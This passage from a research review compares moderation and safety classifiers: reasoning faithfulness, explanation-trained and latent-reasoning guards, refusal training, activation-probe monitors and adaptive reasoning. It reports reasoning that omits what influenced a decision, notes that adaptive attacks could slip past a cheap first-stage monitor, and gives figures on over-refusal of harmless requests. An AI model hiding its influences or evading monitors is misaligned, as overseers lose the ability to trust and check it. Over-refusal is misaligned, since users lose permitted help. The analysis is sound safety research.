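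To measure omissions, they change one attribute of the input and sample many reasoning texts for each version. Let $p_1$ be the share of texts that lead to a given answer when the attribute is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. On the assumption that the answer would have come up without the attribute's help at most at rate $p_0$, the attribute influenced at least this fraction of the answers:

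$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the forum's model removes a post in 60 percent of runs when it comes from a new account and in 45 percent when the same post comes from an old one, $R$ is (60 − 45)/60, or 25 percent. If the account's age is mentioned as a factor in the reasoning for only 5 percent of the removals, it is mentioned in at most a fifth of the cases where it should be.

Bürger and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families on hard prediction tasks. They counted reasoning as necessary for an answer if the model gave that answer a probability below 1 percent without reasoning. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

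An omission of this kind isn't necessarily misconduct, since sex can be legitimate evidence for a diagnosis and the analysis concerns correct answers. The method only gives rates across many texts, so it can't show whether sex mattered in a particular case. But these omissions are enough to refute the general rule that a reader can trust reasoning whenever the model needed it.

The 1 percent cutoff is also a problem for two-label classifiers. A model choosing between "remove" and "keep" will seldom give either label a probability below 1 percent on a case it finds hard, since it could always guess. Most moderation decisions would therefore fail the test of necessity, even when the model relies on its reasoning to get them right. Bürger and colleagues chose tasks with many possible answers for this reason.

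### Explanations from models trained only on labels

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether a model trained on labels can explain its answers when asked. The models decided whether an image makes a message such as "Make coffee at home" persuasive. This is a matter of taste, but the researchers kept only images on which at least three quarters of the human votes agreed.

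One study trained four small models on about 820 examples, once with labels alone and once with explanations before the labels. Balanced accuracy was similar, at 72.1 to 74.6 percent for labels alone and 72.5 to 75.7 percent with explanations. When told to write an explanation before answering, the label-only models lost 5.5 to 9.4 points of balanced accuracy. LLaVA failed to write an explanation in 86.4 percent of cases. Gemma usually wrote one, but its explanation matched its label only 81.2 percent of the time.

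These explanations came before the label, so the models could have used them. Nearly a fifth of Gemma's explanations didn't fit the label, which suggests that Gemma decided mostly from what it had learned in label training, although an unfamiliar prompt may also have confused it.

Models trained on explanations wrote better ones by two measures. Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each explanation described what was in the image, and 79.3 percent did, compared with 61.5 percent for models without this training. The trained models' explanations also matched the labels about 9 percentage points more often. Some of that match comes from the training data, because the teacher models had seen the correct label before explaining it.

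The last measure tested whether the evidence cited in an explanation affected the model's decision. An image editor weakened that evidence, and the researchers checked whether the model became less confident in its label. The untrained models did best on this test. Training on explanations made the text more accurate about the image and more consistent with the label, but the evidence it cited had less effect on the decision.

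### Audits and appeals

An explanation written after the label can't have influenced it, but it may still help a moderator decide, on appeal, whether the post breaks the policy. The moderator can check the explanation against the post and the policy's "unless" clause, whether the model wrote it before or after the label.

An audit for hidden bias aims to find what changed the classifier's decision, and an explanation written after the decision is weak evidence of that. Auditors would do better to change the account's age, keep the post the same and compare the labels. This test works even on a classifier that writes no reasoning. It also takes less compute there, because each version needs only one forward pass and the result doesn't vary with sampled reasoning.

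A fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer too easily, even in an appeal. Liu and colleagues took cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the official labels and asked three annotators to relabel them after showing them the model's verdict and explanation. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while LLaMA Guard 3's rose from 68.47 to 69.37. They take this as evidence that the explanations help to find mislabeled data. Some of the original labels probably were wrong, but the annotators reviewed only GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so the corrections could hardly have lowered its score. Nobody measured how often the annotators would have agreed with the model without reading its explanation.

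A fairer procedure would have the reviewer decide from the post and the policy before reading the explanation. The forum could also ask the model to argue for both labels, to show the reviewer how convincing its case for the wrong one can be. If an explanation cites something that isn't in the post, or supports the opposite label, the forum has good reason to send the case to a second moderator. The forum needs these explanations only for appealed posts, so the classifier doesn't have to reason about every message.

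## Designs that train with reasoning or use it selectively

A classifier can learn from reasoning text during training without writing any when it is used. Other classifiers write reasoning only after the label, or only for uncertain inputs. All these designs are meant to keep most of the accuracy of reasoning while using much less compute. Some have not been compared with the same model trained on labels alone, so it is hard to tell what the reasoning text contributes.

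### Two heads on one model

*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives one language model two output layers, or heads. The classification head uses the activations at the last token of the input to score each label. The reasoning head learns to predict a short explanation that follows the input in the training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these explanations. It was given the correct label but was not allowed to state it. After training, only the classification head runs.

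For the post about the harbor map, the explanation might be "It names the spot and the controller trick, so a reader could copy the cheat." This sentence comes after the post, so the classification head doesn't receive it as input. But the two heads share all the layers below them. To predict "names the spot", those layers have to encode that detail while they process the post, so the classification head can use it too.

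Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two heads' errors:

$$L = \beta\,L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{reason}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is an average over examples and $L_{\text{reason}}$ is an average over tokens, so with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the label counts as much as all the text together, however long the explanations are.

The table shows average scores on seven language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the third column, the models had both heads, but only the label followed the input.

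| Model | Labels only | Two heads, no explanations | Two heads, with explanations | Writes reasoning, then label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.29 | 85.99 | 87.52 | 71.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.09 | – | 87.23 | 78.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.50 | – | 85.05 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.34 | 78.44 | 81.57 | – |

Explanations added 1.5 points for the larger Llama and 3.1 for the smaller one, compared with the two-head models trained without them. These are single runs, and much of the gain comes from tasks on which one of the label-only versions did unusually badly. On a task about causes and effects, the smaller Llama scored 72.2 when trained on labels only, 89.2 with explanations, and 91.4 with two heads and no explanations, so the explanations weren't needed there. If we take the better of the two label-only versions on each task, the averages are 87.2 and 81.3, within 0.4 points of the models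 trained with explanations. Choosing by test score favors the label-only versions, but the result suggests that the true benefit of explanations is small.

The best evidence that explanations help is the smaller Llama's result on 3,000 questions about whether one text implies another. It scored 84.3 in both label-only versions and 87.7 with explanations. Xu and colleagues also paired each input with an explanation of a different input, which cut this model's average to 65.06. This shows that mismatched explanations do harm, but it is weaker evidence that correct ones help.

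The gain in speed is much clearer. The classification head handled 341 to 631 questions per second, 96 to 142 times as many as the same models handled when they wrote reasoning first (about 4 per second). The models that wrote reasoning were also far less accurate, but their training gave the label no separate weight, so their results are a poor guide to how accurate written reasoning can be.

### Replacing written steps with activations

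CoLaGuard, from Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, keeps the extra passes of written reasoning but drops the words. Instead of reading a new token in each pass, it reads its own activations from the pass before. If $h$ is the last layer's activations and $e$ is an average of the model's representations of likely next words, weighted by their probabilities, the next input is roughly

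$$0.6\,h + 0.4\,e$$

The second term keeps the input similar to the word representations that the model learned to read in its original training.

The guard first learns to write its reasoning in full. Training then replaces that reasoning with latent steps, about one sentence at a time. If the reasoning about a post is "It describes a cheat. It names the exact spot. A reader could copy it," the first stage replaces the first sentence with a latent step, and the model still writes the other two sentences and the label. Later stages remove those two sentences too. The latent steps have no targets of their own, so training shapes them only through their effect on the text and labels that follow. The finished guard runs six latent steps and then gives its labels.

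| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Average F1 | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, written reasoning | 83.77 | 4,408 ms |
| CoLaGuard, six latent steps | 83.78 | 342 ms |
| CoLaGuard, latent steps removed | 80.92 | 236 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, labels only | 75.55 | 111 ms |

CoLaGuard matches the reasoning guard in about a thirteenth of the time. But Sai and colleagues did not train a label-only guard on the same data, so we can't tell how much the reasoning text contributed. They credit the reasoning text for the 5.4-point lead over Llama Guard 3 that remains when they remove the latent steps. However, Llama Guard 3 learned from different data. CoLaGuard's training data is the GuardReasoner collection, on which Na's 1-billion-parameter model did as well with labels alone as with reasoning.

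The drop from 83.78 to 80.92 shows that the finished guard uses its latent steps. But a guard trained without them might not need them, since the drop could come from taking away six steps the model has always had. CoLaGuard also made several more passes through the data than a guard that stops after learning to write its reasoning. Training the same Llama model on the labels alone, for as many passes, would address both problems.

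Some evidence suggests that the latent steps do more than carry an early verdict forward. A version that fed back $h$ without $e$ scored 81.82. Its activations for harmful and harmless inputs were already separate at the first latent step and changed little afterward, whereas CoLaGuard's separated gradually.

### Settling the safety decision before reasoning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that several reasoning models complied with more harmful requests when their reasoning was on. Their method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide, before it starts to reason, whether to refuse. They first take a safer model, such as the same model with reasoning off, and record which requests it refuses. They then train a small classifier on those refusals and use it to give every training request a probability of refusal.

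The reasoning model learns to predict that probability from its activations on the request, using an extra linear head that the researchers discard after training. It also learns from ordinary examples to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason about the rest. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model failed to refuse harmful requests. Many of the requests in WildJailbreak are disguised, which makes them harder to recognize.

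| Training | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Example responses only | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Example responses and refusal head | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Direct training on the decision accounts for most of the improvement on the disguised requests. None of this training uses reasoning text about safety. Models trained with two published methods that do use such text refused fewer harmful requests on both sets, but they were trained on different data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

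Ri and colleagues warn that many defenses for reasoning models mainly make them refuse more. PreSafe raised this model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.0 to 11.4 percent. Such refusals rose in four of six models and fell in the other two. The harmless requests came from a collection of everyday instructions, so the test doesn't measure how PreSafe treats harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a player on the forum asking how a cheat works in order to report it.

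This training also builds in the result that probing studies look for. The researchers trained the activations to contain the refusal, so a probe should be able to detect it before the reasoning begins.

In *EASE* (2025), small models learn to reason about safety only for the kinds of adversarial requests they tend to get wrong, and to respond directly to everything else, including plainly harmful requests.

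### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Another option is to put the reasoning text after the decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* compares this order with the reverse in models that choose a car's direction or control a robot arm.

| What the model writes | Driving decisions (F1) | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | 73.49 | 62.0% |
| Reasoning, then action | 72.14 | 67.1% |
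| Action, then explanation | 74.50 | 69.2% |

The explanation comes too late to influence the action, so any advantage over the action-only model must come from training, as with the two-headed classifiers. The advantage was 7.2 points for the robot and one point for driving, where it was about ten times the reported standard deviation. The robot's action-only figure appears to come from earlier work, so other differences may contribute to that result.

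The models that explain afterwards differ from those that reason first in both training and writing order. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another driving model on an equal mix of both orders. With the same weights, it scored 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it acted first. Two general video models were also 1 to 4 points more accurate at answering questions when the researchers simply asked for the answer before the reasoning.

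Reasoning strongly affected these driving models' decisions. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed text that didn't match the scene, F1 fell from 72.14 to 11.84. But the models' own reasoning made their decisions slightly worse. In a weaker driving model, reasoning raised F1 from 63.73 to 68.89. The stronger model also benefited when its reasoning was more concise and better organized. Its average error in planning a path to a target was 1.74 meters when it wrote this improved reasoning first, compared with 1.80 meters when it explained the original way afterwards. So whether a model should reason before deciding depends on both the model and the quality of its reasoning.

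*ThinkGuard* (2025) trains a guard model to give its label in one reply and its reasoning in a second. This worked about as well as ordinary training with reasoning first. A forum could stop after the label for most posts and ask for the explanation only when a player appeals.

### Cheap monitors as a first stage

A chatbot already computes activations for every message it reads. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a monitor could reuse these activations instead of running a separate classifier. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts for training, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

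Their best cheap monitor was a linear probe that scores every token. A single dangerous passage in a long prompt would disappear in an average over all tokens, so the monitor keeps a running average $m_t$ of the token scores $s_t$ and uses its highest value:

$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \max_t m_t$$

At false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, this probe did better than a separate classifier that uses about 2 percent of the chatbot's compute, but worse than one that uses 9 percent. Retraining a copy of the chatbot's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25 percent. Anthropic keeps the architecture secret, so the researchers give illustrative compute figures of 0.1 percent for the probe and 4.25 percent for the retrained layer.

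Such a monitor can also decide which messages go to an expensive classifier. If $f$ is the share of harmless messages that it passes on, the cost per harmless message is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

If the probe uses 0.1 percent as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passes on 5 percent of harmless messages, the two stages together use 5.1 percent of the compute needed to run the classifier on every harmless message. Cunningham and colleagues found that the best two-stage systems cut compute more than tenfold with little loss in performance. Some did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone, probably because the two stages make different mistakes and the first removes some of the second's false alarms.

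Both stages in these tests answer in a single pass, but the second could be a model that reasons. The savings from the probe depend on a large model already reading each message. A forum without a chatbot would have to run one just to use the probe.

The main caveat is that Cunningham and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, in which someone studies a monitor and searches for messages that get past it. The harmful test prompts included successful attacks on other Claude models, but the people who wrote them did not know about these monitors. A two-stage system may be especially vulnerable to adaptive attacks, because anything that fools the low-compute first stage never reaches the stronger second stage.

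### Reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, built models that choose for each question whether to reason. The AutoThink version first gives a probability for every label in one pass, $p_0$. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, that is the answer. Otherwise the model writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, computes new probabilities $p_1$ and combines the two:

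$$p = \begin{cases} p_0 & \text{if } \max p_0 \ge 0.9 \\ 0.25\,p_0 + 0.75\,p_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This combines a confidence router, like the one Han and colleagues tried on company policies, with averaging, like that Chegini and colleagues tried on guard models.

One test case has an exception like the forum's "unless" clause. Under a company's data export policy, any request under a legal hold goes to a human reviewer unless the export has fewer than 100 records. Another rule approves requests for fewer than 500 records from people who have made fewer than two exports in the last 30 days. The request in this case is for 8 records, with a legal hold and no recent exports, so the right answer is to approve it.

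| Label | First answer | After reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.408 | 0.995 | 0.848 |
| Send to a human | 0.567 | 0.005 | 0.145 |
| Deny | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The first answer favors a human reviewer, as if the exception did not exist. Its probability of 0.567 is below 0.9, so the model reasons. In 159 tokens, it goes through the rules, notes that 8 is less than 100 and concludes that the legal-hold rule doesn't apply. The combined probability of "approve" is $0.25 \times 0.408 + 0.75 \times 0.995 = 0.848$. For a request with 3,332 records under the same policy, the model gives "send to a human" a probability of 0.959 in one pass and stops there with the correct answer.

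DecisionPivot is a set of 7,800 generated questions, mostly in pairs that differ in one decisive detail. The 27-billion-parameter AutoThink model answered 39 percent of them directly, with 96 percent accuracy. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57 to 93 percent. It corrected 1,783 wrong first answers (about 87 percent of them) and changed 94 right ones to wrong (3 to 4 percent).

Those figures overstate the advantage over a good single-pass classifier. Zhuang and colleagues also built an Instant version that never reasons. Parts of it read the prompt in both directions, and its weights are averaged over several training runs. The table shows how often each version answered both questions in a pair correctly.

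| Size | AutoThink, reasoning off | Instant | AutoThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| 27 billion | 48.0% | 75.4% | 86.9% |

At 27 billion parameters, AutoThink scores 38.9 points higher than it does with reasoning off, but only 11.5 points higher than Instant. The advantage also depends heavily on the task.

| Task (27 billion parameters) | Instant | AutoThink |
|---|---|---|
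| Triage order | 36% | 84% |
| Ledger reconciliation | 43% | 88% |
| Policy cases | 100% | 86% |
| Clause changes | 98% | 81% |

Instant did better on policy cases at all three sizes that have both versions, and it would probably have got the data-export case right without reasoning. Its advantage seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped a lot on unfamiliar policies. Practice may explain the difference, since the StartLux models trained on other generated questions about following procedures. The policies in DecisionPivot also have numbered rules and exact thresholds, and a threshold like "fewer than 100 records" is much more precise than a standard like "enough detail to copy".

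On a broader collection of public benchmarks, the 27-billion-parameter AutoThink model reasoned on 28 percent of the questions but scored only 0.6 points higher than Instant (73.4 versus 72.8). A forum would therefore need to test both versions on its own posts before paying for the reasoning.

Training a model to answer directly can also damage its ability to reason. When Zhuang and colleagues asked their direct-answer models to reason, the 4-billion-parameter one wrote little or nothing on about 40 percent of questions. The 9-billion-parameter one kept writing until it reached the length limit on about 70 percent. They first trained the models on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

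$$\text{reward} = S(p_1) - S(p_0) - \lambda \max(0,\; n - B)$$

Here $S$ scores how well the probabilities match the correct answer, $n$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $B$ is a length budget and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. A reasoning text earns a reward only for improving on the first answer. With this second step, the 9-billion-parameter model finished 94 percent of its reasoning texts instead of 46 percent and wrote about a third as much. Its accuracy on held-out examples stayed almost the same.

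### Records and changing rules

When a model's reasoning moves into its weights, people can no longer read it. Xu and colleagues list reduced transparency and contestability among the risks of their two-headed classifier. Sai and colleagues warn that CoLaGuard may have inherited biases from its training texts, and that these may be harder to detect than in a guard that still writes its reasoning. AutoThink writes its reasoning only when its uncertainty is high, so there is none to check for its confident mistakes, which are the ones a player is likely to appeal.

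The forum can change its rules more easily if they are in a prompt than if they are in a model's weights. Instant writes no reasoning, but its prompt contains the policy, so the forum could edit the "unless" clause and use the new version immediately. A two-headed classifier trained on the forum's past decisions has the clause in its weights. To change it, the forum would have to relabel posts, get new explanations from the teacher model and train again. A guard like CoLaGuard would also need its training stages repeated. Even then, some of the old rule might remain. In Shi's experiments, fine-tuned models could output a new fact while still using the old one in their internal lookups, so the forum should test a retrained classifier on posts that the old and new rules treat differently.
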